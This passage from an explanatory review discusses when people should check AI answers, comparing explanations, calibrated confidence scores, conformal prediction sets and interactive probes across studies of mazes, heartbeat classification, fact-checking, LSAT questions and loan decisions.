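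| Suggestion only, against drawn path | Large | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) |
| Written path, against drawn path | Medium | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) |
| Written path, against drawn path | Large | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) |
| Bonus of 1 cent, against 50 cents, per correct maze | Large | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) |

On small mazes, the drawn path made no clear difference, presumably because people could solve them almost as fast as they could follow a path. On large mazes, it reduced over-reliance and, in an exploratory analysis, raised accuracy. The researchers had also expected an effect on medium mazes but did not find one.

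The comparison between drawn and written paths is the most informative, because both contain the same moves. A reader of "left, up, right" has to trace each step onto the maze, and people given this version over-relied no less than people given no explanation. Having the information was therefore not enough when it took effort to use. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the bonus for being right was larger, which fits the idea that people choose whether to check an answer.

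In a smaller exploratory experiment, the path turned blue from the point where it illegally crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. In the last experiment, 76 people chose between 100 credits for doing a maze with the suggestion alone and fewer credits for doing it with an explanation. The researchers adjusted the lower payment until each participant had no clear preference. People gave up about 17 more credits for a drawn path on medium mazes than on small ones, and about 19 more for a drawn path than for a written one.

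These experiments show that the effort needed to check an answer affects over-reliance, but the conditions were very favourable. The path crossed a wall whenever the AI was wrong and never when it was right, so anyone who followed it to the end knew for certain whether to accept the suggestion. Explanations from real models don't guarantee this. The stakes were also low, and some participants found the mazes fun.

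Vasconcelos and colleagues had first tried a more realistic task, in which people answered questions about Wikipedia text with the AI's answer highlighted. They expected highlights to help more with five paragraphs than with one, but the effects looked small, so they stopped both studies early and did not report the results. They suspect that five paragraphs were too easy to skim. In the second study, at least 17 of 57 people in the harder condition without highlights said they had skimmed, scanned or searched. So a highlight like the one on the Einstein sentence, Fok and Weld's best practical example, can make an answer fully checkable but still be of little use if the user could have found the sentence in seconds.

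### When a check is worth its cost

A simple rule expresses the trade-off that Vasconcelos and colleagues describe. A check pays if:

cost of the check < (chance of error) × (chance the check finds it) × (loss if it goes unnoticed)

Suppose 10% of a model's answers are wrong, a check finds 60% of the errors, and each unnoticed error adds 200 minutes of work later. The check saves an average of 0.10 × 0.60 × 200 = 12 minutes of later work per answer. A good explanation could shorten the check or help it find more errors. If the check found 90% of them, it would save 18 minutes. If the model were wrong only 1% of the time, the original check would save just over a minute.

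*Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives a version of this rule for AI agents that pass work to one another. A more thorough check is worthwhile if its extra cost is less than the loss from an error, multiplied by the chance of an error and by the increase in the chance of detecting it. But checking an agent's inputs cannot prevent errors that the agent itself adds, so even a perfect check has limited value when those errors are the main problem.

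The basic rule leaves out the time users spend fixing errors and dealing with false alarms. If fixing an error takes 20 minutes, the check in the example saves 180 minutes per error found and is worth an average of 10.8 minutes per answer. If users also wrongly reject 5% of the right answers and waste an hour each time, that average falls by another 2.7 minutes.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) treats checking as a search that can take more or less time. In its example, finding an error that is there takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and missing it wastes 600 minutes. Checking is then worthwhile only if the error rate is above 5 / (600 − 10), or about 0.85%. Above that threshold, the best checking time grows with the logarithm of the error rate. It is about 12 minutes per draft for a model that is wrong 10% of the time and less than one minute for a model that is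 wrong 1% of the time.

As a result, 0.85% of drafts go out with an undetected error in both cases. People check the better model's drafts less, so they finish sooner but their work is no more accurate. Making errors twice as easy to find would halve that 0.85%. Lijo presents this as a formal version of Fok and Weld's argument. The exact result depends on his assumptions about how reviewers search for errors, and his only experiment used an AI reviewer instead of people. The AI reviewer checked more when told that errors were more common, but it switched from checking nothing to checking everything instead of increasing its effort gradually.

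Users also need to know the error rate to apply the rule, and they rarely know it. Lijo calculates that someone would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors to be 95% confident that a model's error rate is below 0.85%. The loss from an error may be just as hard to estimate, or may fall on someone else. For example, a lender's employee saves time by skipping a check, but a mistaken refusal harms the applicant. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) models when people should confirm the steps of an agent's work, but counts only time. It suggests that future work consider compulsory checks before high-stakes actions.

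Requiring a model to make its answers checkable can reduce its accuracy. In *The Price of an Explanation* (2026), a model solved 93 of 120 tasks when it answered directly, but only 68 when it had to produce each answer by writing a program that a user could inspect. Whether checkability is worth this loss depends on how many wrong answers users would otherwise accept.

### Answers that resist checking

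Fok and Weld connect their theory to older research on how groups of people solve problems. For some problems, such as mathematical puzzles, a group needs only one member with the right answer, because that person can convince the others. The psychologists Laughlin and Adamopoulos called such answers demonstrable and gave four conditions for them:

1. The group shares a language or a mathematical system for the problem.
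2. There is enough information to reach a solution within that system.
3. Members who cannot solve the problem know enough to recognise a correct solution.
4. The member with the answer has the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it.

When a person uses an AI, the model takes the role of the group member who has the answer. A maze meets all four conditions, since anyone who knows that paths may not cross walls can check the solution.

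A loan forecast fails the second condition. Two people can submit identical applications, and one may repay while the other defaults because of a later event. No explanation can verify a forecast when the outcome depends partly on chance. This is one reason Fok and Weld would judge users by whether their strategy was sensible rather than by how each case turned out. The applicant can still dispute the grounds for a refusal, such as reported late payments that never happened.

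Chatbot users often do not meet the third condition. A pharmacist may see at once that a quoted passage answers a question about a drug, but a patient may not know whether it applies to the dose or form they take. Tests with experts therefore cannot show that lay users will be able to check an answer using the same explanation.

Even a knowledgeable user can miss an error that comes with a plausible reason, as in the film review. An implausible reason is easier to notice. If a model diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a spot outside the lung, a radiologist has good cause to doubt the diagnosis. But it may still be right, so the radiologist has to read the scan from scratch and has saved no time.

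Language models can produce a plausible reason for almost any answer. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) asked 19 undergraduates to judge whether a model's answers to competition mathematics problems were right. The students were correct 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's justification. The sample was small, so this is weak evidence that justifications make people less accurate, but there was no sign that they helped.

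Zhu and colleagues then used other language models as judges to compare seven models on five sets of questions. The justifications of more accurate models tended to be worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, mainly because these models' errors were harder to spot. Training may contribute to this. On school arithmetic problems, the judges accepted some of one small model's wrong answers before seeing a justification. The justification exposed 71.7% of such errors at first, but only 60.2% after the developers had trained the model on preferences between answers. Such training may make all answers more fluent, including the wrong ones.

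New information in the justifications helped the judges, but a different style or wording that accurately expressed the model's confidence did not. For mathematics, the researchers compared the answer with the model's other attempts at the same problem and pointed out inconsistencies. For factual questions, they used an external fact-check. This fits Fok and Weld's theory, because the new information gave the judges something to check the answer against. It is uncertain whether people would benefit as much, since the judges' verdicts agreed only moderately with the students'.

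## What reliability scores offer, compared with explanations

A reliability score is quick to read, but unlike a path through a maze or a quoted passage, it gives users nothing to check the answer against. It can only help them decide which answers to check. Some scores describe the whole model and others a single case, and a whole-model score can badly mislead someone judging a single case.

### From the whole model to one case

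The physician's heartbeat program labelled 98.3% of its test beats correctly, but a program that called every beat normal would have scored 89.3%. *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* also gives the accuracy for each type of beat. The last column of the table multiplies each type's share of beats by its error rate.

| Type of beat | Share of all beats | Labelled correctly | Errors per 10,000 beats |
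|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 89.3% | 99.6% | 36 |
| Supraventricular ectopic | 2.7% | 70.5% | 80 |
| Ventricular ectopic | 7.1% | 95.7% | 31 |
| Fusion | 0.8% | 70.4% | 24 |
| All | | 98.3% | about 170 |

Supraventricular beats are rare but account for nearly half of the errors. The program also misses three in ten fusion beats, in which a normal impulse merges with an extra one from the lower part of the heart.

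Accuracy by class gives the chance that the program will correctly label a known type of beat, but the physician has the label and needs to know how likely it is to be right. Among 10,000 beats that include 80 fusion beats, the program labels 56 of the 80 correctly. If we assume that it also labels 0.3% of the other 9,920 beats "fusion", that adds about 30 wrong labels. The program then gives the label 86 times and is right 56 times, or about 65% of the time.

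Given the accuracies in the table, a "fusion" label could be right anywhere from 28% of the time, if the program called every other misclassified beat "fusion", to 100%, if it never did. The figure also depends on how common fusion beats are among the patients. If they were half as common in a particular clinic, the label in this example would be right slightly less than half the time. A developer can use the same test results to calculate how often each label is right, and should show the physician that number.

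A confidence score is specific to each case. Classifiers usually compute a number between 0 and 1 for every possible label, with the numbers adding up to 1, and the highest is the confidence score. With a language model, developers can read off the probability it assigned to its answer, or ask it to state its confidence as a percentage.

These raw numbers are often too high or too low, but anyone with enough past cases and their correct answers can adjust them. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) did this in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* with scores from OpenAI's GPT-4o for how likely a statement was to be true. They sorted the scores into 200 bins and replaced each score with the share of statements in its bin that were true.

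### Calibration and discrimination

The adjustment makes scores calibrated, which means that 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. A common measure of how far a model falls short is its expected calibration error. To calculate it, researchers group answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, with larger groups counting for more:

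expected calibration error = sum over groups of (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |average confidence − accuracy|

Suppose half of a model's answers have 90% confidence and 70% of them are right, while the other half have 60% confidence and 50% are right. The calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.15.

Calibration applies to groups of answers. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 100 answers at 80% confidence, about 20 will be wrong, but the score does not show which ones. For that, users need discrimination, the ability of a score to separate right answers from wrong ones. Researchers usually measure it by AUROC, the same measure as the AUC used for the chest X-rays. Here, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half.

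Two hypothetical models each get 80 of 100 answers right. One gives every answer 80% confidence. The other gives 80 answers 95% confidence, of which 76 are right, and 20 answers 20% confidence, of which 4 are right. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their AUROCs are 0.5 and 0.875. A user with time to check 20 answers would find about 4 of the first model's errors and 16 of the second's. The second model's other 4 errors are among its 95% confidence answers, and the score can't help the user find them there.

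Real scores usually discriminate less well than this. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) reviews published results for language models answering factual questions from memory, and finds AUROCs mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. The paper then simulates a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 and an error rate of 25%. To reduce the error rate to 5% by withholding its less confident answers, the model would also have to withhold 52% of its correct answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, it would still lose about 28% of them, and the loss becomes negligible only at 0.95 or above.

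A user who accepts only confident answers faces the same trade-off. The review included older models such as GPT-4. Newer ones may be better at separating their true answers from their false ones, especially if they can search the web, but Yona and colleagues conjecture that models may never be able to do this perfectly.

### Prediction sets

A program can also show a set of possible answers instead of a single answer with a number. The usual way to build such a set is conformal prediction, which Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, describe for classifiers. In its basic form it works like this:

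1. Run the model on new cases with known answers. For each case, record 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label, so that a high number means the model did badly.
2. Choose how often the set may miss the right label, such as 10% of the time. With 999 cases, sort the recorded numbers and take the 900th smallest as the threshold. In general, for *n* cases and a miss rate of α, take the number in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
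3. For each new case, include every label for which 1 minus the model's probability is below the threshold. If the threshold is 0.7, every label with a probability above 0.3 goes into the set.

Sets built this way contain the right label at least 90% of the time, even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated. The guarantee requires only that the new cases come from the same mix as the cases in the first step. The physician might see "normal or supraventricular ectopic" for an ambiguous beat and a single label for a clear one.

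However, the guarantee is an average over all cases, so it has the same weakness as overall accuracy. Fusion beats are only 0.8% of the heartbeat data, so the sets could omit "fusion" for every fusion beat and still contain the right label for 95% of all beats. The physician learns about a particular beat from the size and contents of its set, not from the guarantee.

Cresswell and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 450 participants to test whether people can use these sets. Participants classified photographs of objects, emotions in Reddit comments, or names in Wikipedia sentences. Some had no help, some always saw the model's three most likely labels, and some saw a conformal set. The researchers matched the two kinds of set on how often they contained the right label, but the conformal sets varied in size with the model's uncertainty and averaged between 1.7 and 2.5 labels.

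On all three tasks, people were more accurate with conformal sets than with three fixed labels. This is good evidence that people can use a display that reflects uncertainty. But the trial could not show whether conformal sets are better than a single answer with a confidence score, because no group saw the latter.

The advantage may also depend on the difficulty of the case. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, found that for easy images, people did no better with conformal sets than with the model's top answer or a fixed number of top answers, and sometimes did worse. The sets helped somewhat with images unlike those the model had learned from, particularly when the sets were small. But the guarantee is least secure for such images, because they may not resemble the cases used to set the threshold.

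*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that the best way to use a prediction set is not well defined. A physician who sees calibrated probabilities of 70% for one label and 30% for another can weigh them against the harm of each mistake. A set with the same two labels could mean 50% each or 65% and 35%, and those probabilities might call for different treatments.

### How people read a language model's confidence

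Chatbots rarely display a reliability score, so users have to judge confidence from the wording of an answer. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* compares users' judgements with the models' internal probabilities. Across its main experiments, 301 people saw exam or trivia questions answered by GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

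With the models' ordinary explanations, users' estimates of whether answers were correct had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, only slightly better than guessing. The models' internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78 on the same questions. The developers could therefore have given users a much better indication of which answers to doubt by showing them these probabilities.

The researchers then had the models begin their explanations with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". Users' estimates rose and fell with the wording. The long explanations that raised users' confidence gave an AUROC of only 0.54, compared with 0.57 when the model stated just its answer and how sure it was. When the researchers analysed only responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, users' estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones.

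Users' own answers to the exam questions did not become more accurate, though. They could tell which of the model's answers to doubt but didn't know enough to correct them. Across the exam experiments, people followed the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Someone who can look up a doubtful answer should benefit more from the warning.

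Yona and colleagues want the wording of each answer to match the model's internal uncertainty about it, a goal they call faithful uncertainty. "I am confident" would mean that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again. This is easier to achieve than determining whether the answer is true, but a model that has learned something false will repeat it confidently. Hedging every answer equally would not help, even if the hedge matched the average error rate.

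Explaining the AI's uncertainty may add little. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people were 0.2 to 0.4 points more confident in their decisions, on a seven-point scale, when the AI's certainty was high than when it was low. Explaining the AI's uncertainty or its verdict changed neither people's confidence nor how much they said they relied on the AI.

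People may also notice a score without acting on it. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied people answering questions with AI help. The AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched answers, but explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. This fits Fok and Weld's theory, since specific evidence gives users something to check.

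### Experiments that compare scores with explanations

The classic comparison is *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020). In many earlier experiments the AI was far more accurate than the people, so the researchers chose cases on which the two were about equally accurate. The 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were favourable, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT).

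Some participants worked alone, and others saw the AI's recommendation with its confidence. The remaining groups also saw explanations, either highlighted phrases in the reviews or short written arguments for the LSAT questions. On beer reviews, the AI was right 84% of the time and people working alone were right 82% of the time. People who saw the recommendation and confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw highlights for the recommended answer reached 88%. Human-AI teams were more accurate than either people or the AI alone on all three tasks, but adding explanations never significantly improved the teams' accuracy.

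For beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the AI's recommended answer helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong, so the effects roughly cancelled out. For book reviews, explanations helped even when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could spot those mistakes themselves. Better explanations did not solve the problem, since phrases chosen by one of the researchers did no better overall than phrases chosen by software.

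The confidence score was a strong baseline in the review tasks. The AI made eight mistakes in each set of 50 reviews, seven of them among the 25 reviews where it was less confident. Bansal and colleagues had also calibrated the score in advance. Adding explanations to the score brought no measurable benefit, but because every group with AI help saw the score, the study did not isolate how much the score itself contributed.

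*The Persuasion Paradox* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested scores and explanations separately. Its first study used visual puzzles in which a grid of shapes has one panel missing. The 27 participants chose an answer, then saw the AI's prediction, then an explanation, and could change their answer after each. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the prediction and was 48.8% after the explanation. Confidence hardly changed after the prediction but rose after the explanation, from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale.

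In two further studies, separate groups of 20 people worked on ten puzzles or ten LSAT questions with different kinds of support. The researchers chose the items so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four.

| What people saw | Accuracy on puzzles | Accuracy on LSAT questions |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 24.6% | Not tested |
| Prediction only | 53.5% | 48.5% |
| Prediction and language model's explanation | 57.0% | 72.5% |
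| Prediction and heat map | 55.0% | Not tested |
| Prediction and expert's explanation | Not tested | 55.5% |
| Prediction and probabilities for all options | 60.5% | 47.0% |
| *Model alone* | *60.0%* | *60.0%* |

On the puzzles, no form of support was significantly better than the prediction alone. When the AI was wrong, people who saw the probabilities gave the right answer most often (37.5% of the time, their error recovery rate), compared with 16.2% for people who saw the language model's explanations. With 20 people per group, this difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = .055).

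Cohen and colleagues originally concluded that probabilities led to significantly higher accuracy and recovery than explanations on the puzzles. In their revised discussion, they say only that probabilities had the highest figures. They also now treat one of their best results, 69.5%, as a benchmark rather than a separate group. That result came from a rule that took the AI's answer when its two most likely options were more than 10 percentage points apart and otherwise kept the person's answer. They applied the rule to answers from the 20 people who had seen the probabilities.

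The puzzle groups also got their support from different models. The explanations came from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the heat maps and probabilities came from DCNet, a network built for these puzzles. Because the two models made different mistakes, the researchers had to choose the ten puzzles separately for each group. People may have recovered from more of DCNet's errors simply because those errors were easier to spot.

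The LSAT comparison is better controlled because the predictions, explanations and probabilities all came from ChatGPT-5. People who saw its explanations followed 89.2% of its right answers and recovered from 47.5% of its wrong ones, compared with 55.0% and 35.0% for people who saw its probabilities. Explanations therefore helped people more than probabilities did, both in accepting right answers and in rejecting wrong ones, although people who saw them still missed more than half of the AI's errors. No group answered the LSAT questions without help, so the study has no baseline for judging whether people did better with the AI than alone.

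However, this study compared explanations with uncalibrated probabilities. ChatGPT-5 produced them when asked for its confidence in each option, and it often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers. A calibrated score might have done better, as it did in the review tasks of Bansal and colleagues.

The form of the explanation probably mattered too. An LSAT question is an argument in words, so readers can compare a written explanation with the text. On a visual puzzle, they have to translate the words back into shapes. Similarly, in the maze experiments, a written list of moves did not reduce over-reliance but a drawn path did. Cohen and colleagues suggest this reason, but acknowledge that their studies also differed in the models, the quality of the explanations and the probabilities.

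Written explanations can still mislead readers in other tasks. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people relied on the AI more when it explained its predictions, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. An exploratory analysis suggested that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions.

### Which cases' scores to show

Showing a score for every case may not be best, because people may misuse some scores or put in less effort when they see them. Agarwal and colleagues measured this in an online fact-checking experiment. In the first stage, 1,501 people judged whether statements derived from Wikipedia were true. They could search the web and saw GPT-4o's calibrated probability that each statement was true.

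Participants were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as if they had always followed the AI (73.3%). They did better than the AI when it gave a probability of 50%, which is no help, and were right on 62% of those statements. When it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to follow it. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it gave a probability of 50%.

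The researchers used these results to design five ways of dividing the work, and tested them in a second stage.

| Who decided, and what people saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decided every case, without scores | 68.9% |
| People decided every case, with exact scores | 72.3% |
| People decided every case, with one of three scores (24%, 57% or 81%) | 72.5% |
| AI decided confident cases; people decided the rest, without scores | 74.7% |
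| AI decided confident cases; people decided the rest, with scores | 74.9% |

When people made every decision, scores helped, and three levels worked as well as exact figures. A designer could therefore label the levels "probably false", "uncertain" and "probably true", although the experiment used numbers rather than those words. When the AI decided the cases it was confident about, showing people its scores for the rest made no detectable difference. In this task, the scores were mostly useful for deciding which statements needed a person to judge them.

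People erred more by overestimating their own information than by ignoring the AI's scores. The researchers estimated that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, compared with 0.1 points for correcting the tendency to give the AI too little weight. Professionals may make different mistakes. In *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, Krass (2025) interviewed Moehring about an experiment in which more than 225 radiologists used an AI that was more accurate than about three-quarters of them. On average, using the AI did not make the radiologists more accurate.

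The radiologists did better with the AI when it was confident, but worse than without it when it was uncertain. Moehring said they gave the AI too little weight and also treated its score as independent evidence, although it came from the same X-ray they were looking at. Hiding uncertain scores could therefore help radiologists, but it made little difference in the fact-checking experiment, so a designer would have to test it with the intended users.

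People may also add little to the accuracy of a better model. Agarwal and colleagues estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, if people responded to its scores as they had to GPT-4o's. With web access, the model alone was right on 86.4% of statements. If people made every decision with its scores in view, they would be right on an estimated 83.0%. If people decided only the 13.9% of statements on which they were predicted to do better than the model, overall accuracy would be an estimated 86.7%, barely higher than the model's alone. The researchers checked 20 of Sol's supposed errors and traced 12 to wrong or ambiguous labels in the data, so its true accuracy was probably higher.

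### What another tool has to add

A calibrated confidence score helps people decide how long to spend checking an answer. In the earlier example of when to check, each unnoticed error wasted 200 minutes and a check caught 60% of errors. An answer with 95% confidence is therefore worth checking for up to 0.05 × 0.60 × 200 = 6 minutes, and one with 60% confidence for up to 48 minutes. Without the score, the user would have to treat both answers alike.

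An explanation takes time to read, so it has to improve on what the score already achieves. In the earlier example, the model gave 80 answers 95% confidence and 20 answers 20% confidence. The user will check the 20 doubtful answers anyway, so explanations of those answers are useful if they make the checks faster or more accurate. The other 80 answers contain only four errors. If reading an explanation takes three minutes, reading all 80 takes 240 minutes. If each missed error loses the user 200 minutes, the explanations must reveal at least two of the four to be worth reading. If they also lead the user to accept an error the user would otherwise have caught, they must reveal a third to compensate.

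A fair test of an explanation should use the prediction and a calibrated score as the baseline, not the prediction alone. The explanation passes if it helps people tell right answers from wrong ones that have the same score. Explanations that give users evidence they can check are the most promising, because they can reveal errors even when the model's confidence is high.

Reliability scores cannot replace explanations when a user needs to know why a model made a decision. Suppose a lender's model is 95% confident that an applicant will default. Even if the model's scores are perfectly calibrated, she cannot tell from that number whether the model counted her sex against her.

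## Letting users change the input and question the model

A lender can find out whether a model counts an applicant's sex against her by resubmitting her application with only the sex changed. In this kind of test, called a probe, the user changes the input or asks a further question and sees how the output changes. Unlike a feature attribution, which is a claim about what mattered, a probe shows what the model does when something changes. How much the user learns depends on which change they choose and how they interpret the result.

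### How to run a probe

A careful probe is a small experiment:

1. State what the decision should depend on, or should not.
2. Write down how the output will respond to a particular change if that is true.
3. Make that change and leave everything else alone.
4. Compare the new output with the prediction.
5. Repeat with other changes and other cases, especially if the result was a surprise.

The prediction has to come first because people can find a reason for almost any result once they have seen it.

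Suppose a model puts a woman's chance of defaulting on a loan at 62%, and the lender refuses anyone above 50%. A loan officer who wants to know whether the grounds are acceptable might try the following:

| Change to the application | Officer's prediction | Model's new estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None (same application again) | 62% | 62% |
| Sex: female to male | No change | 62% |
| Late payments: three to none | Below 50% | 57% |
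| Income: €30,000 to €36,000 | Small fall | 58% |
| Hours: part-time to full-time, same income | Little change | 44% |
| Full-time and no late payments | 39% | 31% |

Changing her stated sex does not change the model's estimate. But switching her to full-time work lowers the estimate by 18 points and would get her the loan, while removing all three late payments lowers it by only 5. If most part-time applicants are women, the model may disadvantage women without using their sex. The officer should make the same switch for other part-time applicants to see whether her case is unusual, and check how many of them are women.

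The last row tests whether the effects are additive. If they were, the estimate would fall by 5 + 18 = 23 points, to 39%. It falls to 31%, so late payments matter more to this model when the applicant works full-time. These queries help show the grounds for the refusal and how easily it would change, but not whether she would repay the loan.

### Probing a heartbeat classifier

Anyone can edit the fields of a loan application, but moving a single point on the curve of a heartbeat would mean nothing to a physician. The interface in *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* therefore lets physicians amplify, dampen, stretch or compress the whole beat or a part they select. The researchers chose these four controls with a cardiologist.

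The interface also shows similar beats from the training data. For every beat, the neural network computes 32 numbers in its last hidden layer. The software finds the 50 training beats whose numbers are closest to those of the beat on the screen. A bar chart shows how many have each label, and a row of dots shows them in order of similarity. Users can select dots to overlay the corresponding beats. After each edit, the interface adds a row for the new neighbours and draws lines to connect beats that appear in both the old and new rows.

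In one example, 30 neighbours are supraventricular and 20 are normal. Many of the normal ones have a more prominent T-wave, one of the bumps in the trace, so the physician can look for that feature in the patient's beat. A 60% confidence score would have conveyed the same doubt but given the physician nothing to examine.

Eleven physicians and three medical students tried the interface while thinking aloud. They also used a baseline display, which gave the predicted label, its probability and highlights from LIME, a feature attribution method. Each display showed 12 beats, four of which the model had mislabelled. The researchers recorded how often participants agreed with the model.

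| Display | Agreed when the model was right | Agreed when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Label, probability and highlights | 64% | 73% |
| Similar beats | 70% | 48% |
| Similar beats and editor | 67% | 50% |

With the highlights, participants accepted wrong labels at least as readily as right ones. Seven of the 14 leaned towards the correct label and then persuaded themselves it was wrong. One began to call a beat abnormal, noticed that the model had labelled it normal, and then found a small spike and a normal slope to justify the model's label.

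The similar beats helped participants catch errors. For one beat, most of the neighbours were normal, but a participant saw that the normal ones had a P-wave (another bump in the trace) and the patient's beat did not. The supraventricular neighbours also lacked it, so the participant correctly chose that label.

Ten participants used the editor to test ideas about the model. Some others, particularly the students, could not think of anything to test. The editor did not further reduce agreement with wrong labels. However, it always came last, so practice or tiredness may have affected the result.

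The study did not measure accuracy, and its agreement rates only set limits on it. A participant who did not accept a wrong label may have found the right one, picked another wrong one or, as often happened, asked for more information. With similar beats, participants were right on at least 70% of eight beats, or 47% of all 12. If they had found the right label every time they did not accept a wrong one, they would have been right on 64% of the 12. With the highlights, the limits are 43% and 52%. Compared with the highlights, similar beats could therefore have raised accuracy by as much as 21 percentage points or lowered it by as much as 5.

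### How probes mislead

One physician in this study examined a beat that looked slightly narrow and whose neighbours were mostly ventricular ectopic beats, which start in the lower part of the heart. The physician believed that narrowness was a sign of such beats and predicted that stretching this one would make the output more normal. It did, and the physician became more confident in the ventricular label. But ventricular beats are typically broad, as another participant noted. The result probably should have made the physician doubt the label, because it suggested that the model had called the beat ventricular for being narrow.

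The result has another possible explanation. Almost 90% of the beats in the data are normal, and participants found that some edits they expected to produce an irregular label moved the output towards normal instead. Stretching the beat might have had the same effect regardless of how the model used width. A good probe is one for which the user's explanation and its main alternative predict different results, as compressing the beat would have been here. The output should have become more ventricular if the model associated narrowness with ventricular beats, but more normal if most distortions push the output towards normal.

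Edited inputs can also be unrealistic. A user can easily move two sliders to create an application from a 20-year-old with 15 years of employment, but the model hasn't learned from any application like that. Its output may be arbitrary and is poor evidence of how it treats real applicants. Designers can limit edits to the range found in real cases, and users can look for a real case that differs in the way they want to test.

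Changing one feature at a time fails when features are linked. Suppose a model refuses a loan to anyone who has either late payments or a large overdraft, and an applicant has both. Removing only one doesn't change the refusal, so a loan officer who tests each separately might conclude that neither matters. Features can also change together in real life. Lowering a patient's body mass index (BMI) in a diabetes model while leaving her blood glucose alone shows how the model uses BMI, but not what it would predict if she lost weight, because her glucose would probably change too.

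Users can rarely test every combination of changes by hand. With 11 features and one alternative value for each, there are 11 single changes, 55 pairs and 2,047 combinations in all. Trying a few of them can reveal a fault but can't rule one out. Software can search for revealing changes, though it may return unrealistic cases that a person would have to reject.

### Tools for asking about a model

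*The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) presents an open-source program for people who build or assess models. Users can edit a case and see the new prediction, compare two models, or examine how a model performs on different groups under several definitions of fairness. A lender's analyst could edit one refused application, then check whether the same pattern affects a whole group. The tool needs little code but some setup. *A Visual Tool for Interactive Model Explanation using Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) describes it as flexible but notes that integrating it takes programming skills. An applicant or a busy physician is unlikely to use it without help.

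TalkToModel lets users question a model in conversation instead of through controls. *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes the system, which was built for models that work on tables of data. A language model translates the user's question into a short program of fixed operations, such as selecting patients, changing a feature or listing the most important features. The system runs the program and puts the results into prewritten sentences, so the language model does not write the answer.

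In an example conversation, a user asks what a diabetes model predicts for patients over 30 and what would happen if their BMI rose by 10. The increase raises the share predicted to have diabetes from 53.2% to 69.9%. The user then asks which of these patients the model tends to get wrong. One group in the reply is defined by a BMI above 26.95, glucose of at most 125 and a criterion for family history, and the model is wrong on 62.3% of its 53 members. Someone checking a prediction for a patient in that group would have good reason to doubt it, even without understanding how the model works.

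The system can translate a question into the wrong program and then correctly answer a question the user didn't ask. On three sets of test questions, its best language model produced exactly the right program 64% to 77% of the time. The replies restate which patients they cover, which gives users a chance to notice a mistake.

Slack and colleagues compared TalkToModel with a conventional dashboard in a study of 45 healthcare workers and 13 machine learning professionals. Each person answered five questions with each system.

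| | Dashboard | TalkToModel |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare workers: questions answered | 74.7% | 86.2% |
| Healthcare workers: answers correct | 66.1% | 91.8% |
| Professionals: questions answered | 73.8% | 93.9% |
| Professionals: answers correct | 62.5% | 100% |
| Median time per question | 159 seconds | 76 seconds |

The healthcare workers got about 79% of the questions right with TalkToModel and 49% with the dashboard, if unanswered questions count as failures. But the questions were about the model, such as whether glucose mattered more than age for a particular patient, and nobody had to judge whether a diabetes prediction was correct. One of the professionals said they would almost always rather look at the data than get an answer within seconds.

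### Whether interaction improves decisions

Liu, Lai and Tan tested the effect of letting people change a model's input when making decisions about individual cases, in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021). In one task, people predicted whether a defendant would reoffend. In another, they predicted whether a defendant would break the terms of release before trial, and in a third, they identified someone's profession from a short biography. Each task had 1,296 participants. Some saw the model's prediction with the important features highlighted, while others could also edit the defendant's details or delete words from the biography and see how the prediction changed.

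Being able to edit the input did not make people more accurate, or less likely to accept wrong predictions, than the highlights alone did. But more people found the assistance useful on the two tasks about defendants, so a designer who relied on user satisfaction would have judged the feature a success.

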